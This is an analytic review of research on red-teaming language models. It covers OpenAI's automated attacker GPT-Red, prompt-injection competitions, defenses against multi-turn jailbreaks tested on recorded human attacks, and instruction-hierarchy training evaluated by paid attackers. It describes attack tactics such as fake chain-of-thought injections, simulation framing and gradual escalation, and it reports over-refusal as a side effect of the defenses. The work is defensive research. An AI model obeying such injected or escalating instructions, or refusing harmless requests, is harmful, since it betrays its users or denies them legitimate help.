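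A varied population of defenders encourages an attacker to vary its tactics only in ways that help beat those defenders, within the scenarios that the designers built. People may still use tactics that training never covered. OpenAI also trained GPT-5.6, the model it released that month, after self-play rather than as one of the defenders in it. That training included prompt injections produced by the finished GPT-Red, among many other tasks.

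### How GPT-Red compared with people

The comparison with human attackers uses scenarios from a public competition that the security company Gray Swan AI ran in late 2025. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants, competing for $40,000 in prizes, made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. In the 41 scenarios, the models used software tools, wrote code or operated a computer through its screen.

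In each scenario, participants got a conversation already in progress and one place to insert text. An assistant might be sorting a user's email when it opens a message the attacker wrote. Participants could read the conversation up to that point and knew which harmful action they had to bring about. They didn't know which model they were attacking, because the organizers had replaced the names.

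An attack usually had to make the model take the harmful action and keep the model's final reply from revealing it. In 32 scenarios, a program checked the action and a language model scored the reply. Participants could watch the result, change their text and try again, but the model got only one turn per attempt, so nobody could escalate within a conversation.

OpenAI recreated these scenarios and had GPT-Red attack GPT-5.1. OpenAI reports that GPT-Red succeeded on 84% of scenarios and people on 13%. Wallace and colleagues describe the measure as an average attack success rate. They also tested GPT-5.5 without the special training. GPT-5.5 roughly matched people when it wrote a single attack without trial runs, and did much better with trial runs. A good part of GPT-Red's advantage therefore probably comes from querying the defender, which human participants could also do, though by hand.

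The human figure of 13% is hard to interpret. Dziemian and colleagues compiled a benchmark from the competition that contains 109 successful attacks on GPT-5.1, with at most nine from any scenario. People must therefore have broken GPT-5.1 in at least 13 of the 41 scenarios (32%), and the organizers added that model only partway through. Unless OpenAI's copy left out many of those scenarios, 13% can't be the share of scenarios in which at least one person succeeded.

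The figure is more likely to be an average over individual human attacks, which depends on what counts as an attack. Across all 13 models, people succeeded in 3.2% of their attempts but in 12.8% of the attacks they submitted for judging.

Nasr and colleagues (Nasr is also one of GPT-Red's developers) warn against using the average participant as the standard in such comparisons. Open competitions attract beginners as well as experts, and some participants submit the same thing repeatedly, so the average can make people look weaker than they are. In their own contest, participants counted as a group had a perfect score. Participation was also uneven in the Gray Swan competition, where the 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity. OpenAI's comparison shows that GPT-Red can beat a typical human attack in a given scenario, but not that it can beat the best people.

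The competition also left out part of what red-teamers do. It supplied the scenario, the harmful goal and where the text would go, so participants mostly had to search for wording that worked. A program that can test many variants should be especially good at that. In a remark that SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes from MIT Technology Review, Dylan Hunn, one of GPT-Red's creators, said that compared with a human red-teamer it is "very, very good at finding exactly what will work." Wallace and colleagues state that the result doesn't mean GPT-Red is better than people in general, since people may find new scenarios or classes of attack that it never tried.

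Dziemian and colleagues searched the competition results for attack templates that worked in several scenarios and on several models with only small changes. The most widely applicable template presented the exchange as a simulation and worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. All 63 successful attacks that used it came from one participant. A developer would want to know about such an attack, but an average over hundreds of participants would hide it.

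Other results from the competition favor OpenAI's view. The most successful human strategy was the fake chain-of-thought attack, which narrowly led the runner-up by succeeding in 4.3% of attempts against 4.1%. Wallace and colleagues say their automated attacker discovered the same tactic independently. If so, self-play produced an attack that also worked for people, which is necessary for the protection to carry over.

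Attacks that succeeded against robust models tended to work on other models too. Dziemian and colleagues took the 44 benchmark attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, and reran them on the other models in the competition. The success rate on each model was between 44% and 81%. Attacks that had succeeded against weak models rarely worked on strong ones. Training an attacker against strong defenders might therefore uncover weaknesses that many models share, and fixing those would protect against more than one attacker's style.

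### Comparisons from outside OpenAI

OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal, so outside researchers can't repeat the comparison. The available evidence from elsewhere concerns different kinds of automation.

*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* reports a higher success rate for automated attacks than for manual ones, but the automated attacks came from scripts that users wrote or ran themselves, not from a trained attacker. The average automated session contained 472.5 attempts, compared with 8.0 for a manual one, which may explain much of the advantage. Users who combined manual and automated sessions on the same challenge succeeded in 63.1% of cases. This rate was higher than for manual sessions alone but lower than for automated sessions alone, perhaps because many of these users turned to a script only after failing by hand.

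How sessions were classified could also have affected these figures. The researchers, who work for the company that runs the platform, labeled sessions with over 1,000 requests as automated and those with ten or fewer as manual. For less obvious cases they used a classifier and two language models, and they acknowledge that the process probably labeled some manual sessions as automated. Successful manual solutions took a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 11.6 for automated ones. However, few people would write a script for a challenge they could solve in two minutes, so the easy cases ended up among the manual solutions.

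*Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) compares the push to automate red-teaming with the earlier automation of content moderation. It argues that automation should complement human judgment rather than replace it, partly because red-teamers need opportunities to develop their skills and red-teaming has to adapt as technologies and threats change. A developer that relied on automated attackers for several years might have few people left who could notice what those attackers missed. The paper also points out that red-teaming has no standard definition of success, a problem the 13% figure illustrates.

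### How GPT-5.6 held up

A strong attacker is useful for defense only if a model trained on its attacks also resists other attacks. Wallace and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 in several ways, four of which are summarized here.

| Test | Who produced the attacks | Could the attacker adapt to GPT-5.6? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of attacks from the 2025 competition | People | No | GPT-5.6 resisted 100%, after correction of one grading error |
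| New attacks in the competition's scenarios | GPT-Red | Yes | Under 4% succeeded |
| Strong attacks, datasets and a task domain held out from training | Mostly GPT-Red | No | GPT-5.6 resisted from just over 50% to 89%, depending on the test |
| Direct fake chain-of-thought attacks | A specialized automated attacker | No | GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%, up from 5.2% for GPT-5.1 |

The 100% result is the only one in the table that involves human attackers, and it comes from recorded attacks that nobody adapted to GPT-5.6. The automatic grader marked one attack as successful, but human inspection showed that it had failed.

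Other results from the competition suggest that a model can score almost perfectly on such a replay without GPT-Red. Dziemian and colleagues took 2,679 human attacks that had succeeded against various models and reran them on Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released the year before. Only 2.5% worked. Fewer than a quarter of the attacks had originally succeeded against a Claude or GPT model. The rest had succeeded against models that were mostly easier to break, and such attacks seldom transfer to a robust model. Wallace and colleagues may have replayed a different selection, but any set of old attacks becomes easier to resist as models improve.

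Reasoning settings may also have helped. The competition's organizers turned off extended reasoning, in which a model works through a problem before it answers, for most models, including GPT-5.1. Wallace and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 with roughly high reasoning effort. In Dziemian and colleagues' one direct comparison, the human attacks succeeded 35% of the time against a version of Kimi K2 without extended reasoning and 30% against a version with it. The difference is modest, but it means some attacks in the replay might have failed for reasons unrelated to GPT-Red.

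The test with new attacks avoids the replay problem because GPT-Red could query GPT-5.6 and revise its attacks. GPT-Red's success rate had fallen with each release since GPT-5.3. Wallace and colleagues note that the test leaves out the additional safeguards around OpenAI's products, so real attackers should do worse. The scenarios also differed from those in training. But OpenAI had already used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, so the test can't reveal weaknesses that GPT-Red can't find.

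An attacker who keeps trying may still get through even when the success rate is below 4%. In the human competition, the number of successes against each model grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. People didn't run out of working attacks, even against the more robust models.

The results on held-out attacks are less impressive than the other three. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and kept the stronger half for testing. GPT-5.6 still failed on a substantial share of these stronger attacks and those from the held-out datasets and domain combined. Wallace and colleagues say that grading errors keep any model from reaching 100% on some tests, so not every recorded failure is real. Still, if resistance doesn't fully extend to stronger attacks from the same attacker, it shouldn't be assumed to hold against people who use different methods.

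It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from GPT-Red, because Wallace and colleagues compared GPT-5.6 with earlier models, which differ from it in many ways, and not with a copy trained without GPT-Red's attacks. Several of the earlier models had been trained on attacks from GPT-Red's predecessors. The steady progress from one model to the next fits the view that stronger attackers produce stronger defenders, but better general abilities or other safety training could explain part of it.

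OpenAI designed the attacker, trained the defender and ran these tests. The results could still be correct, and the company disclosed several unflattering ones, but an independent group might have chosen harder scenarios or given skilled people several weeks with GPT-5.6.

### Prompt injection and escalating conversations

The evidence for GPT-Red is about prompt injection, and resistance to that may not help much against escalation. A model can resist prompt injection by keeping track of where text came from, because an instruction inside a search result has no authority, whatever it asks for. In an escalation attack, every message comes from the user, whom the model is supposed to help, so the model has to recognize what the conversation is leading to.

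GPT-Red's training included multi-turn jailbreaks, in which the attacker could steer a conversation for several turns before making the harmful request. But Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-Red had less training on multi-turn attacks and on jailbreaks aimed at forbidden content, and they plan to extend both. The attacks they describe adding to GPT-5.6's training were prompt injections.

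OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a separate test for multi-turn jailbreaks. The attacks use strategies from the company's internal red-teaming and can probe, adapt and escalate during a conversation. They target the model without the product's other safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), published in August, reports that updated versions of two of the models performed about as well as recent predecessors.

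The August versions thus showed no clear improvement on the kind of attack that most resembles human escalation, a month after OpenAI reported large gains on prompt injection. The two results aren't strictly comparable, because the August versions ran at their lowest reasoning setting and their predecessors may also have trained on attacks from earlier versions of GPT-Red. OpenAI calls the results "directional rather than definitive" and is still changing the test. The result doesn't refute the idea of training against stronger attackers, since GPT-Red had little practice at this kind of attack. But it doesn't support the assumption that robustness to prompt injection will automatically extend to multi-turn jailbreaks.

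In the same August document, OpenAI reports different results from simulated and real users. In long simulated conversations about self-harm, with a language model playing a difficult user, 90.1% of the updated GPT-5.6 Sol's replies complied with policy, down from 96.7% for the model it replaced. OpenAI saw no corresponding increase in bad replies when it tried the new model with real users, and said it would investigate the discrepancy. These users weren't trying to jailbreak the model, and the simulation was more pessimistic than the test with real users. Still, the discrepancy shows why a developer needs data from people to know how far to trust a simulated user.

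OpenAI still uses human attackers. The July system card reports that expert humans and external testers looked for gaps in GPT-5.6's safeguards, alongside more than 700,000 GPU-hours of automated searching for jailbreaks that work across many requests. Those safeguards include classifiers that can stop an answer while the model is writing it, so even a very good result against the complete system wouldn't show that the model's training had stopped the attacks.

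## Whether the training stops recorded human conversations

OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 largely against attacks from the program that helped train it. Other researchers have trained a model on one simulated attacker and tested it against a different one. If the protection shrinks when only the attack program changes, it may shrink further when the attacker is a person.

### From one simulated attacker to another

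Rahman and colleagues made such a comparison in April 2025. They fine-tuned two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, in three versions each: with ordinary training data alone, with SafeMTData added, and with their own XGuard-Train added. They then attacked every version with X-Teaming, the source of XGuard-Train, and with ActorAttack, the source of SafeMTData. The attack success rates, as shares of goals, were:

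| Safety data | Llama, X-Teaming | Llama, ActorAttack | Qwen, X-Teaming | Qwen, ActorAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.5% | 44.0% | 79.2% | 21.4% |
| SafeMTData | 49.1% | 8.9% | 77.4% | 8.8% |
| XGuard-Train | 22.6% | 18.9% | 40.9% | 18.2% |

Each training set protected best against the attack that had produced it. X-Teaming still succeeded slightly more often than ActorAttack against the Llama model trained on XGuard-Train, but X-Teaming is the stronger attack and had a much higher success rate against the model without safety data. Relative to that model, XGuard-Train cut X-Teaming's success by 72% and ActorAttack's by 57%. SafeMTData cut ActorAttack's success by 80% and X-Teaming's by only 39%.

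Protection transferred even less well on Qwen. SafeMTData cut ActorAttack's success by 59% but X-Teaming's by only about 2%, so testing only with ActorAttack would have made the model look much safer than it was. The XGuard-Train subset is also much larger than SafeMTData, but size can't explain why SafeMTData protected better against ActorAttack. Rahman and colleagues think SafeMTData fits that one attack too closely.

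The X-Teaming figures for the two Llama models with safety data come from the paper's text. The paper's results table lists higher figures, 52.2% for XGuard-Train and 93.7% for SafeMTData. According to a note, X-Teaming had a larger budget for these, with 50 plans per goal, five rounds of rewriting and ten turns. The 80.5% for the model without safety data doesn't have that note, so it isn't a fair baseline for the higher figures. The text's figures probably come from the standard budget. If so, the larger budget more than doubled X-Teaming's success against the XGuard-Train model, which was trained on X-Teaming's own attacks.

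A later test by Miah and colleagues complicates the pattern. X-Teaming succeeded on 58.3% of goals against their XGuard-trained model, but on only 30.8% against a model trained on the fixed Red Queen scripts. The Red Queen model was also more likely to refuse in general, fully answering 71.1% of the harmless requests in one over-refusal test, compared with 83.3% for the XGuard model. Red Queen training barely helped against ICON, another simulated attacker, which succeeded on 80.0% of goals, compared with 86.7% on the undefended model.

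Miah and colleagues trained their own model, TRACE, on five simulated attackers, and it did better against new ones. The training reduced the success of those five by 77% to 98%. It reduced the success of two attacks that had contributed no training data by 75% and 60%.

Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) also found good transfer in *X-Boundary*. Their method extends circuit breakers, the technique behind RR, with a loss of max(0, cos(r_refusal, r_borderline)), where r_refusal is the activations on refusals and r_borderline is the original model's activations on borderline text, meaning helpful answers to harmless questions that sound alarming. Training tends to turn harmful answers into refusals, and this loss keeps borderline answers from becoming refusals too.

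Lu and colleagues took their multi-turn training data from SafeMTData. Their defense cut ActorAttack's success rate on Llama-3-8B from 58.5% to 16.5%. Crescendo's rate fell by almost the same proportion, from 34% to 10%, and Red Queen's fell from 25% to 1%, though neither attack had produced any of the multi-turn data. The over-refusal rate rose from 6.8% to 8.4% on one test and from 13.7% to 28.7% on another. Plain circuit breakers trained with the same multi-turn data gave similar protection but raised these rates to 23.6% and 52.0%.

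Transfer between simulated attackers thus ranges from almost none to nearly complete, depending on the attacks, the model and the training method. None of these experiments included human attackers, so they don't show how well the protection carries over to people.

### How ShallowDefend trains a model

*SHALLOWDEFEND* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) is the main evidence on whether models trained on simulated attacks resist recorded human attacks. The researchers, from Microsoft Research and the University of California, Davis, trained models with several different methods, then tested them by replaying the 537 conversations that Li and colleagues had kept from their 2024 experiment.

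The method is based on the observation that safety training mostly affects the first few word fragments of a reply. A model that starts by refusing or helping usually continues that way. Escalation attacks exploit this by making a helpful opening seem natural. Ma and colleagues have the model make an explicit decision before each reply, in a sequence they call Assess, Decide, Respond. The model first writes what the user seems to want and whether helping could cause harm, then a label, "comply" or "refuse", and then the reply.

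The harmful half of the training data came from five families of simulated attack, all pursuing goals from AdvBench, a public list of harmful requests:

- SEMA, which uses a language model trained to write multi-turn attacks;
- Crescendo;
- Foot-in-the-Door, which also escalates by small steps;
- Echoing, modeled on a tactic that Li and colleagues had named;
- Hidden Intention Streamline, modeled on another of their tactics, which relies on coaxing the model over several turns.

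The other half consisted of ordinary conversations, matched to the attacks in length and outward form so that neither would give an attack away.

Ma and colleagues generated all the attack conversations in advance. During training, a program sends the attacker's messages one at a time and the model writes its own replies, but the messages don't change in response. Reinforcement learning then rewards or penalizes only the model's last reply, because an escalation attack usually makes its harmful request in the attacker's last message.

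They tried two rewards. The "self-reward" only checks the label. It is 1 if the label matches the known type of conversation and the reply isn't empty, and 0 otherwise. In symbols,

R = 1 if ℓ = g and a ≠ ∅, otherwise R = 0,

where ℓ is the model's label, g is "refuse" for conversations built around a harmful goal and "comply" for ordinary ones, and a is the final reply. The condition on a stops the model from earning the reward by writing "refuse" and then nothing else. This reward needs no judge, since the researchers know which conversations they built as attacks.

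The "external reward" uses HarmBench's classifier to judge the reply. In a harmless conversation, the model earns this reward only by giving real help. The reward also allows a third label for redirecting the user to something safe.

For comparison, Ma and colleagues trained six other defenses on the same conversations: standard supervised fine-tuning (SFT), standard direct preference optimization (DPO), MTSA, X-Boundary, the MUSE defense from Yan and colleagues, and SDGO, which rewards a model according to its own judgments of harm. Because the data is the same, differences between the models should come from the training method. To keep it the same, Ma and colleagues left out defenses whose main contribution is a dataset, including SafeMTData and XGuard-Train, so their results don't show how models trained on those public datasets would handle human conversations.

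### Simulated and human attacks compared

The simulated test had 785 conversations, which used the same five attack families as the training but HarmBench goals that were absent from it. The human red-teamers had also mostly pursued HarmBench goals, so the two tests cover similar subjects. GPT-5-mini judged both tests, and the table shows the share of conversations it judged safe.

| Defense | Llama-3.1-8B, simulated | Llama-3.1-8B, human | Qwen3-8B, simulated | Qwen3-8B, human |
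|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5% | 38.0% | 52.5% | 22.3% |
| SFT | 79.5% | 55.1% | 65.7% | 35.6% |
| DPO | 71.5% | 46.7% | 86.6% | 53.6% |
| SDGO | 61.7% | 39.1% | 52.5% | 33.0% |
| MTSA | 71.6% | 47.1% | 90.2% | 70.9% |
| MUSE | 67.5% | 45.3% | 90.8% | 61.5% |
| X-Boundary | 95.0% | 52.0% | 71.1% | 27.4% |
| Self-reward | 99.5% | 58.5% | 97.6% | 75.2% |
| External reward | 98.2% | 71.1% | 93.6% | 63.1% |

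Every hardened model did worse on the human conversations, but so did both models without a defense. To allow for the different starting points, one can calculate what share of the original model's unsafe replies the defense removed. If the safe rate rises from s₀ to s₁, that share is

(s₁ − s₀) / (100 − s₀).

With self-reward training, the share of simulated attacks in which Llama gave unsafe replies fell from 37.5% to 0.5%, a reduction of about 99%. On the human conversations, the share fell from 62.0% to 41.5%, a reduction of about 33%. Training with the external reward reduced unsafe replies by 95% on the simulated attacks and 53% on the human conversations. X-Boundary reduced them by 87% on the simulated attacks and 23% on the human conversations.

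The gap between simulated and human attacks was smaller on Qwen3-8B. Self-reward training raised the share of safe replies from 52.5% to 97.6% on simulated attacks and from 22.3% to 75.2% on human ones, eliminating about 95% and 68% of unsafe replies, respectively. Training with the external reward eliminated 87% and 53%.

Some of the improvement attributed to training in these calculations came from the instructions to assess and decide before replying. Ma and colleagues gave the same instructions to the untrained models. With the two-label version, Qwen's safe rate on the human conversations rose from 22.3% to 46.9%, an increase that was nearly half of the total gain. Llama's rose only from 38.0% to 44.3%. Qwen's smaller gap is therefore due in good part to how well it follows the instructions before any training on simulated attacks. Unlike Llama, Qwen also reasons in a separate text before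 it writes its assessment, but the experiments don't isolate the effect of that difference.

The 33% for Llama is also uncertain, because Ma and colleagues scored the original Llama model on only 300 of the 537 human conversations. Its safe rate has a margin of error of 5.4 points either way, which puts the share removed between about 27% and 38%. The margins for the human conversations are probably too narrow, because they are calculated as if the conversations were independent. The red-teamers attacked the same 240 goals on four models, so many conversations must share a goal.

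Even so, the difference between 99% and roughly a third is far too large to be due to chance. Results on simulated attacks also didn't reliably predict which defenses would do best against people. On Llama, X-Boundary was over 15 points ahead of SFT on simulated attacks but three points behind on human ones, though the three-point gap could be noise. On Qwen, MTSA and MUSE were nearly tied on simulated attacks, but MTSA was more than nine points ahead on human ones.

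### The cost in refusals

A model can also raise its safe rate by refusing more requests of every kind. Ma and colleagues checked for this with XSTest and XSB, two collections of harmless requests that a cautious model may mistake for harmful ones.

| Defense | Llama, XSTest | Llama, XSB | Qwen, XSTest | Qwen, XSB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | 30.0% | 7.2% | 15.6% |
| MTSA | 10.8% | 36.5% | 38.4% | 53.5% |
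| X-Boundary | 16.8% | 50.3% | 18.8% | 49.1% |
| Self-reward | 20.4% | 54.4% | 26.4% | 56.8% |
| External reward | 21.6% | 50.0% | 16.8% | 42.6% |

The self-reward version of Llama wrongly refused over half of the XSB requests but still gave unsafe replies to 41.5% of the human attacks. Training had made it more likely to refuse without making it good at distinguishing harmless users from attackers. Ma and colleagues describe the increase in over-refusal as a real drawback rather than noise, though they call the loss of helpfulness modest.

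A general tendency to refuse requests can't explain all of the protection. On Llama, X-Boundary and the external-reward model refused almost the same share of XSB requests, but the external-reward model was 19 points safer on the human conversations. On Qwen, MTSA was almost as safe as the self-reward model against human attacks, but it refused 38.4% of XSTest requests, the highest rate of any defense.

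Ma and colleagues also varied the proportion of attacks in the training data. Resistance to automated attacks stayed close to its maximum at every proportion. A larger share of attacks improved resistance to the human conversations, but answers got worse and over-refusal rose steeply. A developer who chose the proportion using only simulated attacks would see little reason to accept these drawbacks.

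### Why the human conversations were harder

Ma and colleagues attribute the lower scores on human conversations to their greater difference from the training data. The harmful goals were new in both the simulated and human tests, but the simulated tests used familiar attack methods, while the human conversations used a new style of attack. Ma and colleagues call the human set the hardest of their five tests.

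Unfamiliarity can't be the whole explanation, because the hardened models did very well on another set of attacks that was absent from training. In *MultiBreak* (2026), Song, Liu and colleagues describe a benchmark of 10,389 multi-turn attacks, most of them written by language models that were repeatedly retrained on their own successful attempts. Ma and colleagues used 500 of these. The original Qwen model was about equally vulnerable to both sets, with safe rates of 23.8% on MultiBreak and 22.3% on the human conversations. Self-reward training raised these rates to 97.6% and 75.2%, eliminating about 97% of unsafe replies on MultiBreak, compared with 68% on the human set.

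This is better evidence of a human-specific gap than the HarmBench comparison, since both sets were new to the hardened model and equally hard for the original one. But it isn't conclusive. The sets aren't entirely separate, because Song and colleagues drew some of their starting material from the human conversations. MultiBreak's attacks also have only two to six turns and the training conversations had at most seven, while some human attacks run to 34. Very long attacks can explain only part of the gap, though, because the human conversations average about 5.4 messages.

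Song and colleagues also replayed the human conversations against five models that had no special multi-turn defense. On a small DeepSeek model, MultiBreak's success rate was more than 50 points higher than that of the human set. Ma and colleagues found the opposite ranking on their hardened models. An attack set's success on ordinary models therefore seems to be a poor guide to its success on hardened ones.

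In 104 simulated attacks, Ma and colleagues forced models to write the decision label "refuse" before their last reply. Even the models without the defense training then replied safely every time. If the same is true of human attacks, the hardened models probably fail mostly because they misclassify the conversation and write "comply", rather than because they write "refuse" and then help anyway.

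The training data may encourage such mistakes because the model only has to distinguish five styles of attack from ordinary chat, and it can do so partly by learning features of those styles. It may then treat an attacker who writes differently as an ordinary user, and a harmless question about a dangerous subject as suspicious. This would explain both the unsafe replies to people and the high over-refusal, but Ma and colleagues didn't test it directly.

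They tested the training without the label by removing the decision step but keeping the assessment, the training data and the external reward. Llama's safe rate on the human conversations fell below that of the original model. Training on simulated attacks therefore doesn't guarantee any improvement against human attackers.

### How much depends on the judge

Ma and colleagues had five other judges score the same tests, and the safe rates varied considerably between judges. For the self-reward version of Llama, the safe rate on human conversations was 58.5% with GPT-5-mini as the judge and 77.8% with Llama Guard 3. GPT-5-mini, the judge in the paper's main comparison, was the strictest of the six on this model, so that comparison gives one of the less favorable estimates of how safe the hardened models are.

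The gap between simulated and human attacks remains when the judge changes, because a lenient judge gives both the original model and the trained model higher scores. The table shows what share of the original model's unsafe replies self-reward training removed, as a range across all six judges.

| Model | Simulated attacks | Human attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97–100% | 33–48% |
| Qwen3-8B | 85–100% | 62–75% |

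Other results vary more between judges. X-Boundary's safe rate on simulated HarmBench attacks on Llama was 95.0% according to GPT-5-mini, 82.1% according to Llama Guard 3, and 53.2% according to Qwen3Guard. Llama Guard 3 gave the original model almost the same rate. Methods of this kind sometimes produce broken or meaningless text instead of a clear refusal, and the judges may treat such replies differently, but the paper doesn't establish the cause of the disagreement.

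Ma and colleagues measured agreement between judges on 3,738 conversations and found only moderate correlations. They warn against treating any single judge's verdict as the truth. They describe all five additional judges as held out from training, but one of them, the HarmBench classifier, supplied the external reward, so its scores for the external-reward models aren't independent evidence. This problem doesn't affect the self-reward models, which never trained on any judge's verdicts.

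On the human conversations, the choice of judge could also change which defense came first. On Qwen, Self-reward led MTSA by 75.2% to 70.9% with GPT-5-mini as the judge, though the margins of error overlapped, while MTSA led by 81.8% to 78.8% with Qwen3Guard as the judge. The evidence that the hardened models resist human attackers less well than automated ones is much stronger than the evidence that any one defense is best.

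### What replay distorts

Ma and colleagues replayed fixed messages in both the simulated and the human tests, so replay alone can't explain why the human scores were lower. Replay does affect what the scores mean for a model facing real users, because real attackers can adapt, which Ma and colleagues acknowledge is still an open problem. Some features of the human dataset also affect the comparison between the simulated and human scores.

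Li and colleagues kept only conversations that had succeeded against one of their defended models. A typical human attempt would probably succeed less often than the 41.5% implied by a 58.5% safe rate. The selection also left out attacks that failed in 2024 but might work on a newer model. The attacks they kept may be unusually good at beating other defenses because they had already beaten one, which would widen the gap between human and simulated attacks. MultiBreak weakens that explanation somewhat, because Song and colleagues also selected its attacks for success, though against ordinary models.

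The dataset's later messages also respond to another model's replies. Li and colleagues published the red-teamers' messages without those replies, so the tested model has to write its own. If it refuses early, the remaining messages may make little sense, and the judge may then score the result as safe.

How much this matters depends on the tactic. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) lists the seven categories into which red-teamers sorted the attacks: obfuscation, hidden-intention streamlining, injection, output formatting, request framing, echoing and direct requests. An attack that disguises the wording of a single request should lose little effectiveness in replay, but one that gradually coaxes the model should lose more because it depends on the model's replies. Replay may therefore make hardened models look best against the human attacks that most resemble escalation.

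Scoring is also a problem because the verdict concerns the last reply. A red-teamer usually stopped once the original model had given the harmful answer, but a different model may give it earlier and then refuse at the end. A judge that considers only the last reply could count that conversation as safe. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends that researchers state whether an attack counts as successful after one harmful reply or only after it completes a whole harmful task.

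Two of the five training families were based on two of the seven human tactics, echoing and hidden-intention streamlining. The human set is therefore only partly the test of unseen attack mechanisms that Ma and colleagues describe, although the conversations themselves were new to the models. This overlap should have helped the hardened models, so the gap on entirely unfamiliar human tactics could be larger. Separate results for each tactic would help show whether it is, but the main comparison combines all seven in one score.

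Despite these problems, the failures are informative. The self-reward version of Llama still produced a reply that GPT-5-mini classified as unsafe in about 223 of the 537 recorded conversations. People had written those messages two years earlier for other models, and nobody changed them for Llama.

Results from prompt injection give a rough idea of how much replay can miss. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested a range of defenses on Qwen3-4B, first with fixed automated attacks and then with attacks that adapted to the defense. On average, the success rate of the most effective attack rose from 21.7% to 41.8%. Some defenses that had looked strong against fixed attacks failed up to half the time against adaptive ones. Part of the rise may come from the choice of cases, because the fixed attacks covered 420 cases and the adaptive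 ones covered only 40, which the researchers had picked as vulnerable. On Llama-3.1-8B, from the model family that Ma and colleagues also used, the average increase was only 11.5 points.

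## Whether the training stops people who adapt to the model

Ma and colleagues replayed existing conversations, so the people who wrote them never saw the hardened models' replies. Someone who did could drop a tactic that failed and build on one that nearly worked.

In March 2026, OpenAI published a test with people who adapt to the model. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (*IH-Challenge*, 2026) trained GPT-5-Mini, one of the company's smaller models, against a simulated attacker, then paid 127 people to attack the original and the trained model. The attackers' goals were mostly harmless, such as extracting a made-up PIN, so the experiment tests whether the training holds against people who adapt, but not whether it stops escalation toward dangerous content.

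### How IH-Challenge trains a model

The training teaches a model which instructions to follow when they conflict. OpenAI's models rank instructions by source. System messages from the company that provides the model come first, followed by messages from the developer of an application, the user's messages, and text returned by tools such as a web search. Let B₀ be the set of all possible replies and Cᵢ the set of replies that satisfy the instructions of the i-th source, counting down from the top. The acceptable replies after each source are

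Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if the two sets overlap, otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁.

The model should follow a lower-ranked instruction only if it can do so without breaking a higher-ranked one. If the system message requires every answer to be in JSON, a structured data format, and the user asks for ordinary prose, the model should keep using JSON.

Each training task consists of a high-ranking instruction, an empty slot for the attacker's message, and a short Python program that checks the reply. The model might have to keep a PIN secret, avoid a banned word or answer only in JSON. Guo and colleagues kept the tasks easy so that failures would come from the conflict between instructions rather than a lack of ability. They left out jailbreaks because a simple program can't objectively decide whether an answer is harmful. Checking replies by program also avoids the unreliable judges that complicate most jailbreak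 research. In one of the paper's examples, a language model judge ruled that the attacker had won even though the defender had followed its instructions.

During training, a language model without safety guardrails writes the attacks. Like GPT-Red, it tests drafts on the current version of the defender and revises them before submitting a final message. The defender then trains on that message by reinforcement learning, with the program's verdicts as the reward. The attacker's weights never change, but its messages get harder to resist because it tests them on a defender that keeps improving.

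Ma and colleagues, by contrast, generated all their attacks before training began. Nasr and colleagues argue that in image recognition, training on attacks produced real robustness only when the search for attacks ran inside the training loop, and only against the kinds of attack the search covered.

A model could pass the PIN tasks by refusing whenever a user mentions a PIN. To discourage this, the training set includes harmless requests that the attacker rewrites to look forbidden, and refusing them counts as a failure. Guo and colleagues also trained versions of the model without some of the tasks. Higher scores are better in every column of the table, including over-refusal, which measures how well the model handled harmless requests.

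| Training tasks | Robustness | Over-refusal | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four groups | 94.1% | 95.0% | 95.7% | 77.3% |
| Without the harmless requests | 95.7% | 83.1% | 97.4% | 61.3% |
| Without the harmless requests and the single-rule tasks | 92.4% | 89.9% | 95.7% | 75.1% |

Leaving out the harmless requests made the model slightly more robust and slightly safer, but lowered its helpfulness score by 16 points. A developer who measured only resistance to attacks would have preferred this version. Removing the single-rule tasks as well restored most of the helpfulness, which suggests that these simplest tasks, several of them about keeping secrets, caused much of the unwanted caution. Even with the full set of tasks, the training lowered GPT-5-Mini's win rate in comparisons of chat answers with o1, an older OpenAI model, from 71% to 66%.

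### The test with 127 people

The red-teamers were remote workers from across the United States, with qualifications ranging from high school diplomas to doctorates. Each received ten assignments, which paired one of 19 task types with one of three systems: GPT-5-Mini, the trained model, or the trained model with an output monitor. The monitor was the same model running a second time to check each reply for violations. If it found one, the attack failed.

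On top of base pay, Guo and colleagues offered a bounty for each pairing of task type and system. The bounty was $30 for every worker assigned to the pairing, shared among those who succeeded. Most pairings had 17 workers, so the bounty was $510. Each successful worker earned more when fewer succeeded, which rewarded effort on hard tasks and discouraged workers from sharing a working attack.

| System | Assignments | Average attempts | Assignments with a success | Success rate per attempt |
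|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 271 | 32.84 | 36.2% | 0.015 |
| Trained model | 265 | 52.39 | 11.7% | 0.004 |
| Trained model with monitor | 268 | 43.08 | 7.1% | 0.002 |

Training cut the workers' success rate by about two thirds, a difference far too large to be chance. Adding the monitor cut it by a further 4.6 points, but this result is less certain because the margin of error is about 4.9 points either way. Workers also made fewer attempts against the monitored system.

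Guo and colleagues interpret the higher number of attempts on the trained model as greater effort. If workers stopped once they had succeeded, some of the increase would have happened anyway, because a more robust model leaves more people still trying.

The 19 task types appear to be the 19 single-rule tasks that the paper lists. The trained model's reward on those tasks had leveled off during training, so more training against the simulated attacker would have helped little. People still succeeded in about one assignment in nine, so the training left weaknesses that paid workers, not all of them specialists, could find by persisting. Their success doesn't show that they wrote better attacks than the simulated attacker, because they made 52 attempts on average and very few worked.

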